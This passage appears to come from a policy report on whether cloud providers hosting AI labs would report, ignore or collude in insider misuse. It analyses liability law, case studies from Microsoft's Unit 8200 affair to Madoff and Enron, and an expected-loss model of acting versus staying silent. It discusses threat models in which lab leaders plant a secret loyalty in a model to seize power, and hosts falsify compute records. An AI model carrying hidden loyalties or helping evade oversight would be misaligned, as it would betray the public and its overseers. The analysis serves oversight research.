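On most of these factors, a hyperscaler would look worse than Twitter did. Twitter carried the messages of ISIS members among those of hundreds of millions of other users, whereas Microsoft knows OpenAI well and gets a large part of its AI revenue from it. If Microsoft only kept the machines running, it would probably still avoid liability because it would lack the required state of mind. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so they require strong proof of knowledge when the help was small and infer knowledge more easily when the help was direct and extraordinary. Renting out computers is a great deal of help, but of an ordinary kind. A court could more easily infer knowledge if Microsoft supplied extra chips off the books for a project that the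 lab's leaders were hiding.

The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is even more favourable to companies that know and do little. Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to copy music illegally. In that time it cut off 32 subscribers for copyright violations and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies that sued also pointed to messages in which employees seemed unwilling to act because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

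In March 2026, the judges overturned the remaining finding against Cox. They held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The record companies had to show that Cox encouraged the copying or that its service had no significant lawful use. It was not enough that Cox knew about the copying and failed to stop it.

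A hyperscaler would pass that test easily, because labs mostly use its machines for lawful work. But the decision concerns copyright law, and the majority stressed that it was reluctant to expand a kind of liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act. A victim of insider misuse would more likely sue for fraud or hacking, and other rules on aiding a wrongdoer could apply to those claims.

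Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, which Justice Jackson joined, is a better guide to those other areas. She agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability too much. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge alone, if the helper was "substantially certain" of the harm and helped anyway. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox had no such knowledge, because each notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have been using.

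A hyperscaler is in much the same position when it sees an unusual computing job and can't tell who ordered it. Even the 80% chance of misuse in the earlier example, reached after an alarm and two more pieces of evidence, is probably not substantial certainty. The position changes if a whistleblower gives Microsoft the chief executive's written plan. Microsoft would then know who the wrongdoer was and what the machines were for, and the wrongdoer would control Microsoft's customer.

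Knowing that some insiders at some labs will abuse their access would not be enough to make a hyperscaler liable, just as similar knowledge was not enough in a 2025 case that Sotomayor cites. Mexico sued American gunmakers, who surely knew that some dealers were selling to drug cartels. It lost, partly because it could not point to specific illegal sales that the gunmakers had helped with.

Hyperscalers may face another risk with partner labs. In copyright law, a company can be vicariously liable for someone else's violation if it profits directly from the violation and has the right and ability to supervise the violator. Cox escaped this liability because an appeals court found that it had gained no direct financial benefit from the copying. A hyperscaler that takes a share of a lab's sales might find that harder to argue if the lab was selling something unlawful, and the consultation rights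 it negotiated to protect its investment could serve as evidence that it was able to supervise the lab. No court in these cases had to consider a host that owned part of its customer.

### Whether it is safer not to know

Knowing about misuse generally increases a hyperscaler's legal risk. Knowledge triggers the few reporting duties that exist, and most claims that the company helped a wrongdoer require it. But the increase is small while the knowledge is vague. A manager who has seen only a chart of unusual electricity use has almost no legal reason to act on it and some reason not to ask for more information. The risk becomes serious when the company knows who is doing what and then gives help beyond its normal service.

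Deliberate ignorance is not a reliable defence. Export officials can treat it as knowledge, and American criminal courts can do the same when someone avoids confirming what they already strongly suspect. A company is safer if it never chose to be ignorant, or did so for a good reason, such as protecting customers' data. A hyperscaler that adopted confidential computing years before a scandal would be in a much better position than one that stopped reviewing a lab's usage records the week after a warning.

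Before March 2026, copyright law gave internet companies a reason to act against customers they knew were infringing. A 1998 law protected companies from some claims if they had a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat offenders. Sotomayor wrote that the Cox ruling makes this protection obsolete, since a company that faces no liability for serving known offenders doesn't need it. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the protection would no longer do anything. Cox is now free to stop sending warnings.

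A hyperscaler that suspects a lab's leaders of misuse also faces more legal risk from reporting them than from staying silent. If it reports them and is wrong, they may sue over the contract or the disclosure, whereas it probably breaks no law by staying silent when it has only a suspicion.

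## What cloud companies, banks and auditors did when they had warning

There is no well-known case of a hyperscaler reporting insider misuse at a partner lab. This is weak evidence about how a hyperscaler would behave, because outsiders would find no trace of a private phone call to the lab's security team.

The closest evidence comes from cloud companies' dealings with other customers, and from banks and auditors. All of them can act as gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can report a client's wrongdoing or block it by withholding their service or approval.

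### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to America's National Security Agency. From 2022, it reportedly used Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The case resembles misuse by an AI lab's leaders, because the suspect was the customer itself rather than a rogue officer.

Microsoft first investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure after press reports and complaints from employees. In a statement of 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did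 on other companies' clouds. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted that the statement was unsigned, and that in it Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents, which suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit daily to build a separate area of Azure for it. One intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed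 what the storage was for, since the unit had told them it was running out of space and the files were audio. Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians and described the work as cybersecurity.

Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. That was 50 days after the article and a little over four months after Microsoft had found nothing wrong.

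Smith also said that nobody had opened the ministry's content. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and the evidence included how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft presumably had most of those records in May too, but in August outsiders told it which customer, country and kind of data to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". So usage metadata was much more useful for checking a specific accusation than for finding the misuse in the first place.

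The May review may also have gone wrong because the best-informed employees were the least forthcoming. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that this is partly why the review cleared Microsoft. Some staff in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and appeared to understand what the data was for. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after headquarters investigated whether the local office had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and that several managers in the office's governance department had left too. Microsoft has not confirmed this account, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the company's final summary of the affair doesn't mention the departures.

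A large cloud company could have the same problem with a partner lab. The engineers who work with OpenAI every day would be the most likely to recognise a strange project, but their jobs would also depend most on keeping OpenAI happy.

The cut-off may have achieved little. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon responded to the Guardian about this. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites unnamed Israeli military officials who claimed, with an obvious motive, that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. But the army had seven weeks' notice, and a lab's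 leaders would need far less time to move a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, a tiny fraction of what Unit 8200 reportedly moved. Finding chips elsewhere to run it on would be harder.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. Microsoft had let the ministry offer evidence that its use of the disabled services was within the rules, which is fair to an innocent customer but gives a guilty one more time. The company also promised stricter checks before national-security contracts, clearer ways to escalate concerns, and an anonymous channel for employees to report misuse of its technology, which an engineer worried about a lab could presumably use.

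Unit 8200 was also a small customer by a lab's standards. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Suppose the figure was $900 million. The comparison with OpenAI's $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 is then:

$900 million / 5 = $180 million a year

$24.1 billion / $180 million ≈ 134

Microsoft gave up revenue from a government customer it had courted at the highest level, which counts against the view that a hyperscaler will never act against a paying customer. But it cut off only some of that customer's services, and only after a newspaper had published the accusation and employees were protesting. In July, 60 investors had also asked it to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI tools. By September, staying silent would probably have hurt Microsoft more than acting. It had not acted in May,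 and it would have had much less reason to act if its only warning had been an odd storage bill.

### A warning to OpenAI about DeepSeek

Microsoft reportedly acted without prompting from the press when the wrongdoer was an outsider and the victim was its partner OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cites unnamed people who said that Microsoft's security researchers noticed a suspicious pattern in the autumn of 2024, in which individuals who might be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface for software developers. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies investigated. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

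DeepSeek was suspected of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. OpenAI's terms restrict this. Whether DeepSeek did it remains disputed, though OpenAI has kept making the accusation. The Taipei Times (2026) described a memo to a US House committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using new, disguised methods to get around its defences.

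This is the closest thing to a hyperscaler warning a partner lab about misuse. Its most important similarity to the rogue employee case is that the lab's leaders wanted to know. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor, so the warning could both protect its investment and please its partner. The case is therefore no evidence of whether Microsoft would bypass those leaders if they were the suspects. It does show how little outsiders normally see of such warnings. The public learned of this one only because somebody leaked it months later, in the same month that DeepSeek's success had shaken the stock market.

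On 29 January 2025, the day of the Bloomberg report, Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) announced that the company's cloud customers could use DeepSeek's new model. The investigation had proved nothing yet, and refusing to offer the model would have done little to protect OpenAI, because anyone could download it free of charge. Still, the suspicion was not enough to make Microsoft give up a popular product. Microsoft would have lost some business by keeping the model off Azure, whereas passing on the warning cost it nothing.

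### WikiLeaks and Parler

Amazon has acted much faster than Microsoft did over Unit 8200, against customers that were worth almost nothing to it. On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, and WikiLeaks moved the site to Amazon's servers. On 30 November, staff working for Joe Lieberman, who chaired the US Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about the site, and Amazon removed it the next day.

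Amazon denied that it dropped WikiLeaks because of the government's inquiry. It said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms, because the group did not own the rights to the documents and might be putting innocent people in danger. Both claims may be true, but the timing suggests that the Senate's question at least prompted Amazon to check. No court had ruled against WikiLeaks, and Amazon did not need to read anyone's private files, since the cables were on a public website. WikiLeaks was soon running the site from Sweden.

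Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. From mid-November 2020, Amazon sent it 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler removed some of the posts, but Amazon concluded that it could not keep up. On 6 January 2021, a mob attacked the US Capitol. Google and Apple dropped Parler from their app stores, and on 9 January Amazon gave Parler about a day's notice that it would stop hosting the site. Parler went offline overnight on 10 January, roughly eight weeks after Amazon first complained.

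Parler sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The contract let Amazon immediately suspend a customer that had broken the rules, and Amazon could show the judge the posts. Parler found another host and returned in mid-February.

In both cases Amazon could prove the violation from public material, and powerful people wanted it to act. Neither would be true of a secret project inside a lab. Amazon's conduct in the eight weeks before the riot is probably the more useful part of the Parler case. It knew of specific posts on Parler calling for violence, and losing Parler would have barely affected its business, but it did no more than send emails. It suspended Parler only after the riot.

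The WikiLeaks case also shows the opposite danger, that a hyperscaler might act too readily. One that drops a customer the day after a senator's office calls could drop a lab under similar political pressure. A government that wanted to punish a lab because its leaders had criticised it could use an accusation of insider misuse as an excuse.

### JPMorgan and Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. For more than 20 years, most of the money passed through an account at JPMorgan or the banks that merged into it. The evidence in this case is much better than in the cloud cases, because American prosecutors had emails and internal reports that outsiders normally don't see, and JPMorgan accepted a detailed statement of facts when it settled criminal charges in January 2014.

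Another bank was the first to notice a problem with Madoff's accounts. In the 1990s its staff investigated a pattern of large payments circulating between his accounts and those of a wealthy JPMorgan client, and could find no legitimate purpose for them. The bank reported the payments to the authorities and closed Madoff's account. JPMorgan kept serving him, and the fraud continued for another decade.

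JPMorgan's software flagged Madoff's account twice, in 2007 and 2008, and employees closed both alerts without finding anything wrong. In June 2007, a senior risk officer told colleagues he had heard at lunch that people suspected Madoff's returns were part of a Ponzi scheme. None of this reached the employees in New York who were responsible for reporting suspicious customers.

JPMorgan examined Madoff closely only once its own money was at stake. Its London office had sold products whose value depended on funds that invested with him, and it had put the bank's money into those funds to cover the risk. In October 2008, an analyst there wrote a long memo explaining why the returns made no sense and how little the bank could verify. The bank then withdrew well over $200 million of its own money. On 29 October it told the British authorities that Madoff's performance looked too good to be true.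 It sent no such report to the American authorities, although bank reporting rules required one. The New York account stayed open. The FBI arrested Madoff on 11 December, after he confessed to his sons.

As part of the settlement, JPMorgan agreed to pay Madoff's victims $1.7 billion, a little under a tenth of its $17.9 billion profit for 2013. It also paid a fine to a regulator and settled with the trustee recovering money for the victims.

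The case partly supports the theory that a financial stake gives a company a reason to investigate. JPMorgan's London office found in a few weeks what its New York branch had missed for years, because the bank stood to lose money. But the bank used what it found to protect itself, and because it could withdraw its money, it didn't need the fraud to stop. Microsoft could not quietly sell its quarter of OpenAI, so it would have more reason than JPMorgan did to get the problem fixed. Anthropic's hosts may be in a position more like JPMorgan's once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock market, although selling on inside information could be a crime.

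The warnings were also spread across a large company, with the analysis in London and the account in New York. Similarly, a large cloud company's investment team might hear a worrying rumour about a lab while a technician in another building sees a strange pattern of chip use, and neither would know what the other had found.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron, a Texas energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. Andersen's job was to check Enron's accounts, so it had far better access to its client than a cloud company has to a tenant. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, a little more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

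In February 2001, a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive and depended on deals with partnerships run by its own chief financial officer. According to an email about the meeting, they also expected that fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, lost his role overseeing the Enron work a few weeks later, after Enron complained about him.

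In August 2001, an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, warned the company's chairman in writing and spoke to someone she knew at Andersen, Enron's auditor. In October, as the American financial regulator began asking questions, Andersen staff in Houston shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the judge had not made it clear enough to the jurors that they could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

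Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001. Even the hoped-for $100 million from Enron would have been only about 1% of that, whereas OpenAI supplied 7% of Microsoft's revenue in its last financial year. So a firm can fail to act on warnings about a client that supplies little of its revenue. But Enron was one of Andersen's biggest clients, and it mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account than to the firm as a whole. This fits the earlier worry that the people at Microsoft who have the evidence might depend on OpenAI more than Microsoft does.

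Of these gatekeepers, Andersen came closest to joining in when it shredded Enron documents. Nobody had to recruit it into the fraud. It had approved Enron's accounts for years, so an investigation of Enron was also an investigation of Andersen. A large cloud company that had ignored a lab's strange project for two years might also be tempted to destroy its records.

### Does dependence on fees bend an auditor's judgement?

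Researchers have tried to find out whether Enron was typical, and the evidence is mixed.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson studied about 3,000 American companies in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). Companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgement. Both can be signs of manipulated profits. Other researchers who reanalysed such data found the result depended heavily on how they measured the fees and adjustments.

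Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam used a more direct test in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, also from 2002. An auditor who doubts that a company can survive another year must say so in the audit report, which clients dislike because it can scare off lenders. Among more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble, auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give that warning.

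In *Does Size Matter?*, J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis studied a question even closer to the hyperscaler's, whether auditors go easy on the clients they depend on most. They compared clients by their importance to the local office that audited them, and found that auditors were, if anything, more conservative with the biggest ones. A likely explanation is that a scandal at a large client does the most damage to the auditor's reputation and brings the biggest lawsuits.

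All three studies compare companies that chose their own auditors and services, so something else about those companies could explain the results. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids that problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent tests found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants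 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the client's control over the fee. The result also may not apply to large American accounting firms, which could be sued into bankruptcy. The auditors of small Gujarati factories had little reputation to lose and almost no chance of being caught.

Together, these studies suggest that dependence on a client does the most harm when nobody is likely to check the gatekeeper's work. This is a bigger problem for hyperscalers than for auditors, who sign public opinions that investors can later hold against them. A hyperscaler publishes no opinion about the labs it hosts, and nobody rechecks what it saw.

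### Who brings fraud to light

In 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, each with more than $750 million in assets, that came to light between 1996 and 2004, and worked out who had exposed each one. Leaving aside the cases in which the company's own managers or board came forward, the shares were:

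| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator | 7% |

Stock analysts, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), shareholders, lawyers and others accounted for the rest. No group exposed even a fifth of the frauds. Auditors and the financial regulator, whose job was to look for fraud, together exposed no more of them than employees did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

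Financial rewards led more employees to expose fraud. American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers, and this applies especially often in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries.

A hyperscaler has some of the access that employees have, but none of the groups in the table is a supplier. Unit 8200's storage on Azure came to light much as this study would predict. People inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence talked to journalists, and Microsoft acted afterwards. For misuse at a lab, the equivalent would be an engineer at the hyperscaler contacting a newspaper or a regulator, whatever the hyperscaler does.

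The study covers accounting fraud and similar offences at listed companies, where shareholders can sue and short sellers can profit from bad news. Nobody outside the lab can bet against a secret loyalty in an unreleased model, so fewer people would be looking for it.

### The cases compared

| Suspect | Importance to the gatekeeper | Who raised the alarm | What the gatekeeper did | How long it took |
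|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 (Microsoft) | Hundreds of millions of dollars expected over five years | Journalists, using sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence | Cleared the customer, then cut some services | 50 days from the August article |
| Group possibly linked to DeepSeek (Microsoft) | Unknown, probably small | Microsoft's security researchers | Warned OpenAI, its partner and the victim | Not public |
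| WikiLeaks (Amazon) | Negligible | Press reports and a Senate committee's staff | Removed the site | One day after the inquiry |
| Parler (Amazon) | Very small | Amazon, then the public after the Capitol riot | Sent complaints, then suspended service | About eight weeks, and four days after the riot |
| Madoff (JPMorgan) | A client for over 20 years | Another bank, then JPMorgan's London staff | Withdrew its own money and told only the British authorities | Over ten years from the other bank's report |
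| Enron (Arthur Andersen) | $52 million in 2000 | Andersen's own specialist, then an Enron employee | Kept the client, later shredded documents | It never resigned |

The companies acted fastest against the smallest customers, while JPMorgan and Andersen kept serving long-standing clients until those clients collapsed. This fits the idea that companies are more patient with customers who bring in more revenue, but six cases are too few to establish it. Unit 8200 fits less well, because it may have been worth more to Microsoft each year than Enron was to Andersen, yet Microsoft cut off some of its services within two months of the August article. The cases also differ in how clear the evidence was. Anyone could read Parler's posts, but few people saw the paperwork for Madoff's fictitious trades. Amazon might have acted just as quickly against a large customer that had broken its rules in public.

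Most of these cases are also famous because something went badly wrong. Had JPMorgan reported Madoff in 2007, its role might have drawn little attention. A cloud company that stops a thief with a phone call has no reason to announce it, so such successes are missing here. Also missing are gatekeepers that stayed silent about clients who were never caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, uses Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the companies carefully, and many more frauds came out at those companies than at others. From the difference, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light.

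The largest gap in the comparison is that no gatekeeper in the table depended on the suspect as much as a hyperscaler depends on a partner lab. None held a quarter of the suspect's shares or had a $100 billion contract with it.

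## Acting, staying silent or joining in: how the incentives add up

Hyperscalers have more at stake in their partner labs than any past gatekeeper had in a client, so past cases aren't enough to establish what a hyperscaler would do. A simple model can at least show which facts the decision depends on. It compares the company's expected losses from acting with its expected losses from staying silent.

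### A model of the choice

Suppose a hyperscaler has noticed something odd at a lab but doesn't know whether it is misuse. In the leadership case, acting means openly opposing the lab's leaders, such as by reporting them to the authorities or cutting off their access to computing. In the rogue employee case, it means privately calling the lab. The figures in the table are invented, and losses are in billions of dollars.

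| Symbol | Meaning | Leadership case | Rogue employee case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the misuse is real | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | Loss from acting if the misuse is real | 40 | 0 |
| F | Loss from acting if the lab is innocent | 5 | 0.1 |
| x | Chance that outsiders later learn the company knew | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E | Loss if they do | 60 | 20 |
| h | Chance that the misuse succeeds | Varies | Varies |
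| H | The hyperscaler's own loss if it succeeds | Varies | Varies |

A hyperscaler that acts loses D if the misuse is real and F if it isn't. One that stays silent loses nothing if the lab is innocent. If the misuse is real, the silent company risks exposure, and it also risks whatever the misuse itself would do to it. A company that cares only about its own expected losses therefore acts if:

pD + (1 − p)F < p(xE + hH)

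For simplicity, this assumes that acting always stops the misuse.

The leadership figures build on the earlier examples. The $40 billion for D could consist of $24 billion lost on a 24% stake, $10 billion of rent lost in a tight market, and $6 billion in disputed bills and lost revenue share. If the misuse came out later, the same stake would lose $36 billion. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers make up the rest of E. The two sides are then:

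Acting: 0.1 × $40 billion + 0.9 × $5 billion = $8.5 billion

Silence: 0.1 × (0.3 × $60 billion + hH) = $1.8 billion + 0.1hH

So the hyperscaler acts only if hH is more than $67 billion, and hH depends on the kind of misuse. An executive who trades on inside information does the hyperscaler almost no direct harm, so it stays silent. If a scheme would cost $200 billion, the hyperscaler would act only if the scheme had at least a 34% chance of success. If a coup would destroy a $2 trillion hyperscaler, the threshold would be only 3.4%.

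The hyperscaler counts only its own losses, which can be a small part of the total. Suppose a secretly loyal model has a 5% chance of succeeding, and success would cost the hyperscaler $200 billion and the public $5 trillion. Then hH is only $10 billion, and the hyperscaler stays silent. With a 10% chance that the misuse is real, the public's expected loss is:

0.1 × 0.05 × $5 trillion = $25 billion

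That is about three times what acting would cost the hyperscaler.

In the rogue employee case, by contrast, the incentives favor warning the lab. A grateful lab does not punish its host for a true warning, so D is zero, and a mistaken call causes little more than embarrassment. Calling has an expected cost of $0.09 billion, against at least $0.6 billion for staying silent. With these figures, it is worth calling whenever the chance of misuse is above about 1.6%. Even the unreliable alarm in the earlier example, which was right 4% of the time, would justify a call. However, the model only covers what happens after the company has noticed something, and the cost of monitoring may still deter it from looking.

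### Why better evidence may not be enough

In the leadership case, with every other figure unchanged, stronger evidence lowers a hyperscaler's threshold for acting but doesn't remove it, so a hyperscaler might not act even when it is sure of the misuse.

| Chance that the misuse is real | The company acts only if hH exceeds |
|---|---|
| 4% | $142 billion |
| 10% | $67 billion |
| 29% | $34 billion |
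| 80% | $23 billion |
| 100% | $22 billion |

Good evidence removes the fear of a false accusation, which accounts for more than half the cost of acting when p is 10%, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a true accusation. Even a company that is certain loses $40 billion by acting, compared with an expected loss of $18 billion plus hH if it stays silent. Fear of exposure alone would be enough to make it act only if the chance of exposure were above two in three.

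Publicity can raise that chance. Suppose a newspaper prints the accusation, p is 0.8, and outsiders are certain to learn what the company knew. Acting then costs $33 billion and silence costs at least $48 billion, so the company acts whatever its estimate of hH. D would also be smaller, because the lab's value would already have fallen. Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 before and after the Guardian's article fits this pattern.

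Evidence can also raise x by itself. If a whistleblower gives Microsoft the chief executive's written plan, Microsoft would know that the whistleblower could give it to a journalist too. A technician's chart of strange electricity use, by contrast, may never be passed on. The source of the evidence may therefore matter as much as its strength.

### Anchors for the invented figures

The best available guide to x comes from accounting fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that about a third of frauds are detected, which is close to the 30% in the example. The margin of error runs from 24% to 45%, and the paper treats the estimate as an upper limit, since even the scrutiny after Arthur Andersen's collapse may have missed some frauds. For a hyperscaler, x should be lower still, because outsiders would have to discover both the misuse and the host's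 knowledge of it.

The same paper helps estimate E. It uses an earlier finding that a company loses about 25% of its share value when its fraud comes out. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at approximately $135 billion in October 2025. A quarter of that is about $34 billion, close to the $36 billion assumed above.

The damage to the hyperscaler's own reputation is harder to judge. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo studied how the share prices of British financial firms reacted when the regulator announced that it had punished them. On average, the firms lost about nine times as much in market value as they paid in penalties. But share prices fell only when the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, and did not react when the victims were people who didn't trade with the firm, such as those harmed by money laundering.

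If investors in cloud companies behave the same way, E depends on who the victims are. A secretly loyal model could harm Microsoft's customers, the businesses that bought it through Azure, whereas a rigged election would harm voters, most of whom aren't Microsoft's customers. Leaving out the $24 billion for lawsuits, fines and lost customers would reduce E to $36 billion and raise the threshold for hH from $67 billion to about $74 billion. This is a rough guide, because investors might react more strongly to a company that had concealed an attempted coup than to a bank with lax money-laundering controls.

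### A quieter way to act

An open break is the most expensive way to act. A hyperscaler could instead approach one of the lab's independent directors in private. Suppose this costs $10 billion if the misuse is real, because the lab loses its chief executive but avoids a public scandal, and $1 billion if the suspicion is false. The expected cost is:

0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $1 billion = $1.9 billion

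That is almost the same as the $1.8 billion cost of silence before adding hH, so the company would act if hH were more than $1 billion. If the approach had only a 50% chance of stopping the misuse, the threshold would be $20 billion, still far below $67 billion. Private action is therefore much more likely than a public report, even when the public needs to know.

But the company may never contact a director. It will probably start with a quick call to the lab's security staff and be told that the job is confidential research. It can then show later that it did something, and going further would cost billions. The easiest course is to record the answer and close the file, as JPMorgan's employees did with the alerts about Madoff.

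### What the model leaves out

The model treats the hyperscaler as having one set of losses, but the people inside it stand to lose different things. A manager who expects to change jobs before anything comes out might count only a third of E. Even if certain, that manager would have reason to act only if hH exceeded $34 billion, compared with $22 billion for the company. The manager may not care much about hH either.

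A warning usually has to pass through several such people. If it needs four of them to pass it on, and each does so 70% of the time, the chance that it reaches the top is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

Because one person is enough for a leak, the risk grows with the number of people who know about the suspicion. If each of them has an independent 3% chance of telling a journalist or regulator, the chance of a leak among n people is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is 26% for 10 people and just over two in three for 37. At two in three, fear of exposure alone would lead a company that was sure of the misuse to act. Executives who wanted to stay silent would therefore keep the inquiry small or end it early. Employees don't decide independently, because one person's resignation or leak can encourage others, so the true chance could jump suddenly.

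The company also faces this choice again every month. Waiting to gather evidence is often sensible, but a hyperscaler that comes forward after a year has to explain what it did in the meantime. If that adds $10 billion to D, a company that did not act in January will find it harder to act in December.

Acting may also fail to stop the misuse if the lab can move the project to another host. Each host may hope that another will report first and face the consequences.

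Silence could cost an owner more than the model includes, because hidden misconduct can damage the lab even if nobody discovers it. Dyck and colleagues use an estimate that undetected fraud costs a company about 11% of its share value because of the effects of covering it up. An owner with a $135 billion stake would lose about $15 billion at that rate. Including this loss in the 70% of cases that stay hidden would lower the threshold for hH from $67 billion to about $57 billion. The loss would be smaller if the lab's leaders used its models for private ends but still ran the business as well.

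Money isn't the only motive. People inside a cloud company may refuse to hide a coup because it is wrong, or because they fear prison. A cautious board might also act on a 1% risk of losing the whole company, even though the expected-value calculation favors silence. Both considerations make action more likely in the worst cases, where the stakes are easiest to grasp. They have much less effect when the only evidence is a strange job on a few thousand chips.

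### From passive benefit to a shared lie

A hyperscaler can profit from misuse without agreeing to anything, because it collects rent and a share of revenue from the lab and owns a stake in it. It could also gain from a successful seizure of power, since a new ruler would need computing and might favour its existing supplier. H would then be a gain instead of a loss, and the hyperscaler would have even less reason to speak up.

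A provider could go beyond staying silent and lie on the lab's behalf. Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to help enforce rules on labs, but they warned that when the provider and the lab are close partners or the same company, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. For instance, a lab might understate the size of a training run, and its host might change its own records to match.

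Their claim is an inference from who profits, and they give no example of a host and a lab doing this. It is most convincing for lies that make the lab more valuable, such as hiding a run that would have needed a permit. It is weaker when a chief executive secretly makes a model loyal to one person, because the executive benefits but a shareholder in the lab gets a product that could ruin the company.

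Economists have a standard model of deals between a supervisor and the person supervised. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an owner, a worker whose effort the owner can't see, and a supervisor who has some information about that effort. In one example, the supervisor is an engineer who checks a sample of the worker's products for faults and reports to the owner.

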